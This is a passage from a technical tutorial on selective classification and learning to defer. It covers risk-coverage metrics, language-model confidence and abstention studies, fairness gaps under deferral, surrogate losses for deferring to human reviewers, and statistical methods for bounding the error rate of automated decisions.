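| 8 | Right | 80% | 1/8 = 0.125 | 0.10 |
| 9 | Wrong | 90% | 2/9 = 0.222 | 0.20 |
| 10 | Wrong | 100% | 3/10 = 0.300 | 0.30 |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. Selective risk doesn't always fall as the system defers more. Here, it rises when the system goes from 80% coverage to 60%, because the two extra predictions it defers are both correct.

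The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarizes the curve in one number, and lower is better. The simplest version averages the ten selective risks, which gives 0.096. The best possible order, with the errors at ranks 8, 9 and 10, would give 0.065, and a random order would give 0.30 on average. Since even the best order leaves some area, part of the AURC reflects the classifier's errors and not the quality of the score.

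Published areas are not always comparable. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points with straight lines and divides by the width of the range they cover. That method gives 0.090 for the same ten cases, although the difference shrinks with more data. How ties are handled also affects the area. *ShiftGuard* averages over all possible orders of tied cases, so the result doesn't depend on how the file was sorted.

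### Faults of the area measure

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that the AURC gives too much weight to errors at the very top of the confidence ranking. With ten cases, an error at rank 1 adds 0.293 to the area and an error at rank 10 adds 0.010. This can make a worse system look better. For example, system A might have errors at ranks 1, 9 and 10, and system B at ranks 4, 5, 6 and 7. System A makes fewer errors and has an AUROC of 0.67, while B's ranking is no better than chance. Yet B has the lower, and therefore better, AURC, at 0.307 against 0.324.

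The proposed repair, the AUGRC, averages the residual error rate instead of the selective risk over all coverages. Moving an error up one rank therefore worsens the score by the same amount anywhere in the list. In the example, A scores 0.13 and B 0.22, so the better system ranks first. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, and switching measures changed the top three on five of them. In one case they examined closely, the result depended on a few confident errors, many of them on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled.

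Neither area measures how well a system will do at the coverage it will use. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* interprets the AURC as the expected selective risk when coverage is picked at random, but nobody runs a system that way. Suppose a second score ranks the ten cases in the table with errors at ranks 7, 8 and 10. It has a slightly lower AURC than the first score, 0.092 against 0.096, and the same AUGRC. But at 80% coverage its selective risk is 1/4, twice that of the first. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports the same kind of reversal in a real experiment.

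The areas are useful for research on scores in general. For a particular system, it makes more sense to compare scores by their selective risk at the coverage the reviewers can support, or by their coverage at the highest acceptable risk. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules, reports the latter alongside the area.

### What deferring a third of cases achieved

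*Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (Das, Dasgupta and Dutta, 2025) reports that deferring 34.5% of cases cut the error rate from 16.8% to 6.9%. The network sorts virus particles for gene therapy into three types by their contents. It misclassified 52 of 310 test particles. After recalibration it misclassified 51, and the system deferred 107 particles, including 37 of those 51.

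That left 14 errors among 203 automated decisions, a selective risk of 6.9%. The residual error rate is 14 out of 310, or 4.5%. The comparison with 16.8% is fair because the two rates are the same when the system defers nothing. The fall in selective risk means that the score helped identify errors, but the system also sent reviewers 70 particles that the network had classified correctly, about two for every error caught.

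Because the result comes from only 203 decisions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 11%. Das and colleagues chose the threshold to keep the rate at or below 5% on the training data, but the rate on new cases was higher. Setting a reliable limit for new cases requires a separate statistical procedure.

Their score measures the geometric distance between the predicted probabilities and complete certainty. This distance depends only on the highest class probability, so it ranks cases in exactly the same order as that probability does. Entropy did about equally well, with an AUROC near 0.80. Five versions, including one without recalibration, caught between 70% and 73% of the errors at the same deferral rate, so the choice of recalibration method hardly mattered. A builder could have had nearly all of the benefit by using the highest class probability without recalibration.

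### Language models as classifiers

A language model can act as a classifier if the prompt lists the classes and asks for one. There are four common ways to get a confidence score from it:

- Token probability uses the probabilities the model assigned to the pieces of text in its answer. This works well for a one-word label. For longer answers, *I-CALM* (2026) notes that the score depends on how the builder combines the probabilities, and that wording and length can distort it.
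- Stated confidence is a number the model gives when asked how sure it is. It works even if the provider hides the token probabilities.
- Self-checking asks the model whether its own answer is correct and uses the probability of "true" as the score, often written P(True). It needs a second run.
- Agreement between samples is the share of repeated runs that give the same answer, like the vote count in Derner's robot study. An error that the model makes every time looks like certainty.

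No method is best in every case. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared self-checking with token probabilities on multiple-choice questions. Self-checking was clearly better on a set of science questions for several models, but unreliable on TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. A model that has learned a misconception may well confirm it when checking its own answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that stated confidence helped to predict when a model would abstain, even after accounting for token probabilities. But it was a poorer guide to whether the answer was right, which is what matters for deferral.

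Telling a model in its prompt to abstain below a threshold is not a reliable substitute for a confidence score, because the abstention rate can depend much more on the prompt's wording than on the threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on short factual questions. The models were told to abstain if their chance of being right was below a stated threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points.

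Besides judging their own accuracy poorly, the models mostly ignored the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that an answer was correct and asked whether to give it or abstain. They averaged 0.04 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly). Larger models may do better. Moon cites a study in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, although at 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored worse than a model that always abstains.

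Making a threshold stricter can never increase the number of answers if the threshold is applied outside the model, as Moon did with recalibrated P(True). But when Moon fitted the recalibration on one set of questions and applied it to another, the method did worse at 0.75 than the models' own decisions with the "I abstain" line.

Some questions have no right answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include over 35,000 unanswerable questions. One example is how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the dog's weight isn't given. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than their counterparts without it, and often gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. A language model judged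 the replies and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample, so small differences in the results are unreliable. The tested models, such as GPT-4o and o1, are several generations old, and current ones may behave differently.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models showed internal signs of recognizing unsolvable problems but failed to abstain. If that is common, a score taken from the model could catch cases its replies do not flag. For a system that has to defer reliably, the safer design is to extract a score, check it on labelled cases of the same kind and apply the threshold in ordinary code.

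### Error gaps between groups of people

A single confidence threshold can help most people and harm some. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones et al., 2021) shows that deferral can widen the gaps in error rates between groups even as the average error rate falls. The gaps widen because confident errors are concentrated in one group.

Suppose a classifier classifies 1,000 cases, 900 from a majority group and 100 from a minority group. It makes 90 errors in the majority group, all with low confidence. It makes 40 in the minority group, all with high confidence, because it relies on a clue that works for the majority but is misleading for the minority. The system defers the 200 least confident cases: the 90 majority errors, 60 correct majority cases and 50 correct minority cases. Overall selective risk falls from 13% to 5%, but the minority group's selective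 risk doubles from 40% to 80%, because 40 of its remaining 50 decisions are wrong.

Jones and colleagues found that deferral can still work well if the classifier is equally accurate for all groups before it defers anything. They trained the classifier to do as well as possible on its worst group, a remedy described in the survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023).

Later work has looked more at who gets deferred. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that uncertainty tends to be concentrated in under-represented groups, so abstention can amplify existing disparities. Whether extra deferral harms people depends on what happens next. In the mammography example, two radiologists read a deferred woman's scan as usual, but a deferred loan applicant may wait weeks for an answer that others get immediately.

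The choice of score can change the gap between groups. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested three models that classify images by comparing them with text descriptions. The groups were kinds of image, not people. In one dataset, some waterbirds appear on land and some land birds on water. With thresholds set for 80% coverage, the margin left the least-covered group 13 to 22 percentage points below overall coverage. Using the highest logit cut that shortfall to 4 to 6 points, but raised overall selective risk by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On a second dataset, of objects in six settings, the highest logit raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points. A score that is fairer on one dataset may therefore be worse on another, so each system needs its own test.

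Their procedure works for groups of people too:

1. Set one threshold on separate data, without using group labels, and apply it to the test cases.
2. Calculate coverage and selective risk for each group, with a confidence interval for the risk. Sahoo and colleagues report no group risk based on fewer than 25 automated decisions.
3. Compare each group's risk with a group-blind reference, which automates the same overall numbers of right and wrong predictions but picks them without regard to group. In one test, the worst group's risk was 28.1% against a reference of 22.7%, so the score was treating that group worse than its error rate alone would explain.
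4. Mix random noise into the original score and see how far that narrows the coverage gap. Noise always evens out coverage eventually, at the price of more errors, so a new score is worth having only if it does better than this.

Results for a broad group can hide problems in the smaller groups within it. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) criticizes the usual practice of checking only broad groups, because abstention based on confidence affects small subgroups most. If a subgroup has too few cases to measure its risk, the builder has to collect more or admit that the risk is unknown.

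An outside auditor also has to check whether the owner has manipulated the confidence scores. Rabanser shows that an owner can train a classifier to assign low confidence to its predictions for a chosen group while they stay accurate, then use the apparent uncertainty as a pretext for denying that group automated service. Overall accuracy looks normal, but checking calibration within the group can reveal the manipulation. If the classifier assigns a confidence of 0.6 to predictions for these people and is right 95% of the time, the uncertainty is not genuine. To detect this, the auditor needs data of their own that includes enough people from the group.

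## Training a model to defer where the reviewer does better

The cost-based thresholds allowed for reviewer errors, but only at the same rates on every case. Real reviewers are better at some cases than others, which a confidence threshold can't take into account. Learning to defer accounts for this variation by estimating the reviewer's chance of being right on each input.

### The loss and the optimal rule

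*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) defines one loss for the classifier and the reviewer together. A case adds 1 to the loss if the classifier decides it and is wrong, or if the system defers it and the reviewer is wrong. Otherwise it adds 0. The average loss over all cases is the error rate of the whole system.

To minimise this loss, the system defers an input when the probability that the reviewer is right is at least as high as the highest class probability. If each review also adds a loss of c, where an error adds 1, the reviewer's probability must be higher by at least c. Chow's rule is the special case in which every deferral adds the same loss, regardless of the reviewer's accuracy.

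Suppose a reviewer is right on 70% of a certain kind of case. The system should keep a case if the classifier has an 80% chance of being right and defer it if the classifier has a 60% chance. A fixed threshold of 0.9 would defer both. With 100 cases at each of these two levels, the fixed threshold produces 60 errors and 200 reviews, while the optimal rule produces 50 errors and 100 reviews.

A threshold of 0.7 would have done just as well here, because the reviewer was equally good at both kinds of case. Learning to defer helps when the reviewer's accuracy varies. Suppose the classifier is right on 90% of cases of type A and the reviewer on 98%, while for type B the figures are 60% and 50%. With 100 cases of each type, the expected errors are:

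| Rule | Cases deferred | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Never defer | None | 50 |
| Threshold of 0.7 | B | 60 |
| Threshold of 0.95 | A and B | 52 |
| Optimal rule | A | 42 |

No confidence threshold can defer A and keep B, because the classifier is more confident about A.

The optimal rule leaves the B cases to the classifier, which gets 40% of them wrong. This classifier and reviewer can't do better together, but that error rate may still be unacceptable. Learning to defer minimises total errors without limiting selective risk, so a builder who needs a limit has to impose it separately.

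### A surrogate loss with a "defer" output

A neural network learns through many small changes to its weights, each in the direction that lowers the loss. The system's error count gives no such direction, because a tiny adjustment to the weights usually changes no decisions and leaves the count the same. Developers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss.

Mozannar and Sontag add one output to the network, "defer", alongside the classes. Softmax turns all the scores into shares, written q below, and the system defers if "defer" has the largest share. The loss on each training case is:

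loss = −log q(correct class) − r × log q(defer)

Here r is 1 if the reviewer was right on that case and 0 if not. When the reviewer was wrong, training raises the share of the correct class and lowers the shares of all other options, including "defer". When the reviewer was right, training rewards both the correct class and "defer".

At the minimum of this loss, each class share is the true class probability divided by 1 plus the reviewer's chance of being right. If the reviewer is right 70% of the time, "defer" gets 0.7/1.7, or 0.41. A class with 80% probability gets 0.8/1.7, or 0.47, so the system keeps the case. A class with 60% probability gets 0.35, so the system defers, as the optimal rule requires.

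A surrogate loss is consistent if minimising it leads to the optimal rule, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model. Real systems have neither, so Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) also consider realizable consistency. A loss has this property if, whenever some model of the chosen type would make no errors together with the reviewers, minimising the loss finds such a model. Mozannar and Sontag's loss has the first property but not the second. Mao and colleagues prove that a new loss, which also works with several reviewers, has both.

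A surrogate that has the second property but is not consistent can still fail completely. Mozannar and Sontag tested an earlier loss of this kind on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the system learned never to defer. The network fit its training images almost perfectly, so the classifier always looked better than the reviewer on those images.

### Training in one stage or two

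The optimal rule suggests a simpler method: train a classifier as usual, train a second model to predict whether the reviewer will be right, and compare that prediction with the classifier's own probability of being right. Mozannar and Sontag object that the classifier then can't adapt to the reviewer. Suppose the classifier can only separate classes with a straight line, and the data contain a large group that the reviewer classifies perfectly and a small group that the reviewer finds hard. A line trained on all the data may fit neither group. If training takes the reviewer into account, the line can fit the small group while the reviewer handles the large one.

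On 200 simulated datasets of this kind, the joint method was 6.4 percentage points more accurate than the two separate models. This gain required a modified loss that trained the classes only on cases the reviewer got wrong. With the original loss, joint training did no better than the separate models.

One-stage training trains the classifier and the deferral rule together. Two-stage training starts with a finished classifier and trains only the deferral rule. One-stage training can help the classifier and reviewers perform better together, but it may also produce a classifier that does poorly on the cases that would normally be deferred. That matters if the reviewers are unavailable or the system fails to defer. Two-stage training leaves a tested classifier unchanged, and it may be the only option if the classifier is too expensive to retrain.

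Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, give a two-stage method. They make two weighted versions of the training set, one weighted by how well the classifier did on each case and the other by how well the reviewer did. A small network then learns to tell the two versions apart, and its score shows which one a new case resembles more. The builder sets the deferral rate by choosing a threshold on this score, and can change the rate later without retraining.

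### Several reviewers

With several reviewers, the system should compare the classifier with the reviewer most likely to be right on the input. An extra reviewer can't make the optimal rule worse, since the system can ignore them. But *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that training with more reviewers can make both the classifier and the whole system worse.

The usual approach gives the model a "defer" output for each reviewer and trains it to raise the output of every reviewer who was right. At the minimum of the loss, the model's output for each class is that class's probability divided by 1 plus the sum of the reviewers' accuracies. If the two most likely classes have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, their outputs are 0.33 and 0.17 with one reviewer who is right 80% of the time, and 0.035 and 0.018 with twenty such reviewers. The order is still correct, but the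 gap is so small that a model trained on limited data can easily confuse the classes. This is a form of underfitting, in which the model fails to learn patterns in its data.

Their remedy, PiCCE, rewards only one reviewer per training case: the one with the highest current score among those who were right. The divisor then never exceeds 2, however many reviewers there are. The table shows the whole system's error rate with the usual loss and with PiCCE. The ImageNet reviewers were simulated specialists in dog breeds, and the other two datasets have real annotators.

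| Dataset | Reviewers | Usual loss | PiCCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 4 | 42.7% | 42.1% |
| ImageNet | 20 | 48.0% | 41.3% |
| MiceBone | 2 | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| MiceBone | 8 | 16.7% | 13.4% |
| Chaoyang | 2 | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Chaoyang | 8 | 3.4% | 2.0% |

On Chaoyang, the error rate still rose with more reviewers under PiCCE, although it fell in a version built on a different base loss.

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) finds that when PiCCE rewards one correct reviewer, it lowers the scores of all the others who were also right. A reviewer with a small early lead can therefore keep being chosen, while a specialist in rare cases never is. In a simulation of this problem, PiCCE never picked the specialist on cases that other reviewers had also got right.

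One proposal is to stop requiring the class and reviewer probabilities to add up to a single total. One part of the network estimates the class probabilities with an ordinary softmax, and a separate output for each reviewer estimates the probability that this reviewer is right. The system then compares the highest class probability with the highest reviewer probability.

In a test on CIFAR-10 with 32 simulated reviewers who had largely the same skills, the new method was right on 91.9% of images. The classifier alone was right on 90.8%, PiCCE on 85.9%, the usual loss on 71.2% and the loss of Mao and colleagues on 70.3%. The classifier trained with that last loss was right on only about one image in ten, no better than guessing, so the loss's proofs of consistency evidently did not help it train well here. With real human answers from the CIFAR-10H dataset, the differences were much smaller.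 The new method was right on 96.2% of images and the others on about 95% to 96%.

If the classifier and the reviewer estimates use separate networks, this method is the same as training two models independently, an approach Mozannar and Sontag had criticised. When Montreuil and colleagues tested separate networks on images of clothing, training them in one stage rather than two changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Sharing part of the network raised accuracy by about 0.4 points. The advantage of joint training may therefore be small when the classifier is flexible enough to learn all the cases.

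### When reviewer decisions are few or missing

Each training case needs an input, the correct answer and the reviewer's decision. The correct answer has to come from a source other than the reviewer, such as a biopsy or a panel of specialists, or the reviewer will appear to make no mistakes. Many archives record only a final diagnosis, so a builder may have to pay people to review old cases again.

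Developers can reduce the reviewer's work by collecting decisions on some of the cases and predicting the rest. The losses above depend only on whether the reviewer was right, which is easier to predict than the exact answer. Mozannar and Sontag tried this with 5,000 images that had an annotator's answers and 50,000 that did not. They simulated the annotator by sampling from the answers many people had given for each image. They trained a model on the 5,000 images to predict where the annotator would err on the others, then trained the deferral system on both sets.

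The system was right on 96.3% of test images, compared with 95.2% for the annotator alone and 95.1% for the method with two separate models. It deferred 48% of images to the annotator, compared with 21% for the separate models, so part of its advantage over the separate models came from more human work.

*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) trains one model for a whole group of reviewers. The model uses a summary of a few of a reviewer's past decisions to predict where that reviewer will be right. With 100 labelled images for each reviewer, the combined system was right on about 89% of CIFAR-10 images, against 76% for a deliberately weak classifier and 82% for the reviewers. Half the reviewers in the test were new to the system, which adapted to each of them using 50 of their past decisions.

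These reviewers were simulated, and each was always right on eight of the ten classes and always wrong on the other two. Ramgolam and colleagues say that the method needs this kind of consistency in its initial labels, and that noise in such a small set can do a lot of damage. People who tire or change their habits are unlikely to be so consistent.

With weak reviewers, who were right on only two of the ten classes, every version of the system was less accurate than the classifier alone, by 0.9 percentage points at best and 12.3 at worst. The optimal rule could never do worse than the classifier alone, because never deferring is always an option. A builder should therefore compare a trained system with both the classifier and the reviewer working alone.

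The comparison should include different groups of people. In Mozannar and Sontag's experiment on detecting offensive tweets, the classifier wrongly flagged harmless tweets 23 percentage points more often when they were in African-American English. The gap was 3 points for a simulated reviewer who was equally accurate on both groups. Combining the classifier and the reviewer by comparing their confidence widened the gap to 45 points. Mozannar and Sontag's jointly trained system was not significantly fairer.

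### Learned deferral and uncertainty scores on eye images

Collecting reviewer data and training a deferral rule takes much more work than setting a threshold. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) compared learned deferral with plain uncertainty scores on 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. They used 70% of the images for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing.

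All the methods used the same type of network. One learned method trained the classifier and a "defer" output together. The other trained an ensemble first, then a small network that used the ensemble's predictions and uncertainty to choose a class or defer. The five uncertainty methods were:

- the class probability from a single network, with values near 0.5 counted as uncertain
- an ensemble of ten networks
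- Monte Carlo dropout
- SWAG, which samples ten networks from a distribution fitted to the weights seen during training
- a Bayesian neural network, which learns a distribution over its weights and also samples ten times

For the last four, the uncertainty was the variance of the ten outputs. Variance measures disagreement, so an image that gets 0.5 from all ten networks counts as certain.

The researchers trained each learned method ten times with different penalties for deferral, and tried 200 thresholds for each uncertainty method. On the images that the system did not defer, they measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on glaucoma images and on healthy ones, so a system can't score well by calling every eye healthy. Before any deferral, the methods scored between 0.67 and 0.77.

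If a system defers the right images, balanced accuracy should rise with the deferral rate. It did for the single network's class probability, SWAG and the Bayesian network. With the two learned methods, it rose at first, then began to fall at a deferral rate of about 15% for one and 40% for the other. With Monte Carlo dropout, accuracy fell as the deferral rate rose.

The learned methods were also hard to control. Small changes in the cost setting caused large changes in the deferral rate, and the researchers struggled to find settings that gave high rates. Each attempt required retraining. The uncertainty methods had a milder version of this problem. Many of their scores bunched near zero, so a small change in the threshold could defer every image. Choosing the threshold by rank, for example to defer the most uncertain 20% of validation images, would avoid much of this.

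The two-stage method mostly deferred images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. A likely reason is that its classifier recognised only 44% of glaucoma images but 98% of healthy ones, so deferring anything that looked like glaucoma was an easy way to avoid errors. Sending suspected disease to a doctor is not a bad policy in itself, but the glaucoma images left for the classifier are then mainly the ones that look healthy to it, and it will miss them.

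The researchers tested the methods on unfamiliar images by adding blur or random noise at five levels. Blur made little difference to most methods. With noise, only SWAG and the Bayesian network still improved as they deferred more. The two-stage method got worse at every deferral rate because it deferred images it would have classified correctly. For the one-stage method, lowering the penalty for deferring sometimes led to less deferral.

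The seven methods were also tested on photographs from a camera that was not used for the training data. All had a balanced accuracy between 0.44 and 0.55, about the same as guessing, so comparing their deferral made no sense. A system needs some other way to detect a change like this in its inputs before it relies on any of these scores.

The results are a good reason to try an uncertainty score first, but they don't settle whether learning to defer works. Wundram and Baumgartner acknowledge that they tested only two learned methods on one dataset. More importantly, neither method used reviewer decisions. Both applied a fixed penalty for each deferral, so they learned when the classifier was likely to be wrong, which an uncertainty score also measures. The study therefore could not show whether knowing the reviewer's strengths helps. Its measure also left out the deferred images, so matching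 cases to reviewers better would not have improved the results.

### When learned deferral is worth the trouble

Soen and colleagues did use the reviewer's performance in training, although their reviewer was a second, usually larger, neural network. They compared their two-stage method, which learns when to defer, with a threshold on the first network's confidence, and measured the whole system's accuracy at every deferral rate. The two methods did about equally well on clean data, but the learned one was consistently better when some training labels were wrong, when some classes were rare, or when the reviewer specialized in certain classes.

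The threshold did worst on a set of skin images with a specialist reviewer, because it sent the reviewer cases that were hard for the classifier, including many that were even harder for the specialist. The same problem arose in the example with types A and B. But using reviewer data doesn't guarantee a good deferral rule. An established two-stage method also did very badly on these images, and another learned method failed with a specialist on a different dataset.

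Learned deferral is most promising when reviewers have clear and stable specialities and there are enough of their past decisions to learn from. If the reviewer is better than the classifier at nearly everything, the main task is choosing which cases the classifier can safely keep, and a confidence threshold can do that with much less data. A builder who is unsure can train a two-stage deferral rule on top of the existing classifier and compare it with a threshold at the same deferral rate, counting both the classifier's and the reviewer's errors.

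### When each side knows something the other doesn't

Even a perfect deferral rule can only choose between the classifier's answer and the reviewer's. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can limit accuracy. Suppose there are four possible diagnoses. The patient's vital signs narrow them down to two, and the patient's history narrows them down to a different two, with only one diagnosis in both pairs. A classifier given only the vital signs is right half the time, as is a doctor who knows only the history. A deferral system that can't predict which of them will be right can't do better than 50%. A model given both pieces of information is always right.

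One approach is to train a second classifier that also takes the doctor's input, which could be an opinion, a test result or a written report. The system can make only a fixed number of requests, so it asks for this input only when it is likely to reduce the error enough to justify one. The second classifier then gives the final answer, so the doctor contributes information but doesn't make the decision.

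Another option is to give the reviewer more information. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) trains a system to choose both a reviewer and an extra source of information for that reviewer. The same source may correct one reviewer's mistakes and add nothing for another, so the system has to estimate the error rate for each pair of reviewer and source. It picks the pair with the lowest expected loss, including the fees for both.

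Buying every source for every training case would be expensive, so their method can also learn from cases with some sources missing. It uses one reviewer's unaided decisions, known for every case, as a reference. Suppose this reviewer is wrong on 20% of cases of a certain kind. If another pair is wrong on 10% of the cases this reviewer gets right and 60% of the cases they get wrong, the pair's error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60%, or 20%. In most of their tests with a fixed budget, buying some sources for more cases worked better than buying all of them for fewer.

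## Bounding the error rate of the automated decisions

One way to limit selective risk, the error rate among the automated decisions, is to choose the lowest threshold that meets the limit on labelled data. Das and colleagues did this for their virus particles, but the system exceeded the limit on new particles. Zhou and Wang (2026, *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*) simulated this method with a 5% limit and 200 labelled cases, and the chosen thresholds exceeded the limit in 49% to 73% of trials.

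The lowest threshold that meets the limit is often one where the labelled data happened to contain few errors. A reliable method has to leave a margin for chance, and a wider one when there is less data.

### Searching for a threshold

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives a procedure for calculating this margin. With the classifier and its confidence score already fixed, the builder picks a limit on selective risk, say 2%, and an acceptable probability of failure, δ, such as 5%.

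1. Take held-out data, meaning labelled cases that played no part in training, and sort them by confidence score.
2. Set the threshold at the middle case, so that the system automates the more confident half, and count the errors in that half.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true selective risk at this threshold.
4. If the bound is below the limit, try a lower threshold, which automates more cases. Otherwise, try a higher one.
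5. Repeat, halving the remaining range each time. This binary search takes about log2(m) steps for m cases, or 10 steps for 1,000 cases.

If the system automates n of the held-out cases and gets k of them wrong, the upper bound is the value of b that solves this equation:

sum from j = 0 to k of C(n, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ / (number of steps)

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. The left side is the probability of k or fewer errors if the true error rate is b. This is the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper-Pearson bound.

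Dividing δ by the number of steps corrects for trying several thresholds. Any one bound may be too low by bad luck, and with ten bounds the chance that at least one is too low can be up to ten times as high. With δ = 5% and ten steps, each bound is therefore allowed at most a 0.5% chance of being too low.

The table shows the first four steps of an invented search with 1,000 held-out cases and a limit of 2%.

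| Step | Cases automated | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Next threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1 | 0.2% | 1.5% | Lower |
| 2 | 750 | 8 | 1.1% | 2.5% | Higher |
| 3 | 625 | 3 | 0.5% | 1.7% | Lower |
| 4 | 687 | 6 | 0.9% | 2.3% | Higher |

After six more steps, the system would automate between 625 and 686 of these cases. The search can end on a threshold that failed, so the builder should use the last one that passed.

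Geifman and El-Yaniv's best-known result is on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used about 25,000 held-out images and a δ of 0.1%, and counted a prediction as correct if the true class was among the network's five most likely classes. With an error limit of 2%, the system decided 59% of the test images and was wrong on 1.9% of those. When only the top class counted, it decided 26% at the same limit.

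Those networks are long out of date, but the procedure is still used, for example in *When should we trust the annotation?*, the paper on identifying molecules. The procedure's weak point is that its proof assumes the builder fixed every threshold in advance, when each one depends on the results of earlier steps. This does no harm if selective risk always falls as the threshold rises, but the risk-coverage curve showed that the risk can also increase.

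### Learn then test

A later method, *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), avoids this problem by fixing a list of candidate thresholds before anyone looks at the held-out labels. For each candidate, it tests the hypothesis that the selective risk is above the limit. The p-value is the probability of seeing as few errors as were observed, or fewer, if the risk were exactly at the limit. If the p-value is small enough, the candidate is safe to use.

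The simplest correction for testing several candidates is again to divide δ by their number. *ShiftGuard* did this for 315 combinations of score, threshold and amount of data, so each could fail with a probability of only 0.016%. With 1,000 held-out images and an error limit of 5%, the system automated 85% of the test images and was wrong on 2.05% of those. Most of the gap between 2.05% and 5% is the margin that allows for chance variation in the held-out sample.

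Fixed-sequence testing is less conservative than correcting for multiple tests. The builder tests the candidates in order, from the strictest to the most lenient, each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. No correction is necessary, because the procedure can approve an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, which has probability at most δ. The p-values of the four thresholds in the table, from strictest to most lenient, are 0.05%, 0.1%, 1.6% and 3.6%. All are below 5%, so if the builder had fixed these thresholds in advance, the system could automate 750 cases instead of at most 686. The sequence must not start too strictly, though, because at a limit of 2%, a threshold that automates fewer than 149 held-out cases fails even if it makes no errors.

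Learn then test also works with other measures of error and with several limits at once. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives a single guarantee for both selective risk and coverage, which rules out a system that meets its error limit by deferring nearly everything.

### Guarantees that hold on average

Both methods give a high-probability guarantee. If many builders each collected their own held-out data and ran either method with δ = 5%, at most 5% of them would get a system whose error rate is over the limit. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) presents a method with a weaker guarantee. It keeps the error rate averaged over all those builders within the limit, but many of their systems may be over it.

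For a classifier that can defer, the method picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

(wrong automated decisions + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

where n is the number of held-out cases, including those the system would defer. Adding 1 treats the next case as an error. With 1,000 cases and a limit of 2%, the method allows 19 errors. A guarantee with 95% probability would allow only 12.

This formula bounds the residual error rate, not selective risk. The proof requires that raising the threshold never increases the quantity being bounded. The residual error rate meets this requirement because a higher threshold can only remove automated errors, but selective risk can increase. When a quantity doesn't meet the requirement, it can exceed the bound by a wide margin.

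In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of tumour pixels that a model could miss. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the model missed an average of 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Roughly 45% of the splits were therefore probably over the limit, although part of the spread comes from measuring each result on only 781 images.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the average guarantee to selective risk by adding a correction that depends on how far the chosen threshold moves when one case is left out. On ImageNet, with 1,000 held-out images and a target accuracy of 90%, the correction was 0.6 percentage points. Without it, accuracy was just under 90%. Angelopoulos estimates the correction by resampling the data, and there is no proof yet that this estimate is always large enough. *Conformal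 Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) gives average guarantees for either measure and can also weight errors by severity.

| Method | What it limits | Where the guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold search, learn then test | Selective risk | In at least 1 − δ of the possible draws of held-out data |
| Conformal risk control (2022) | Residual error rate | On average over the held-out data and the new case |
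| Extensions from 2026 | Selective risk | On average over the held-out data and the new cases |

Someone responsible for a single system usually needs a bound that holds with high probability, because a bound on the average error rate across possible systems still allows this one to exceed it.

None of these guarantees applies to a single case. The selective risk is about 1% if 99 in 100 automated cases have a 0.1% chance of being wrong and the other has a 90% chance. Error rates for whole groups can also be far from the average. Zhou and Wang tested a detector of AI-generated images with a limit of 20%. Among the images it accepted, the error rate was at most 2% for two of the image generators but between 23% and 30% for two others.

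### How many test cases a claim needs

Suppose a builder wants to show with 95% confidence that selective risk is below 0.1%. The best possible test result is no errors at all. If the true rate were 0.1%, the probability of n correct automated decisions in a row would be 0.999^n, and this has to be 5% or less:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) = 2,994.2, so 2,995 cases

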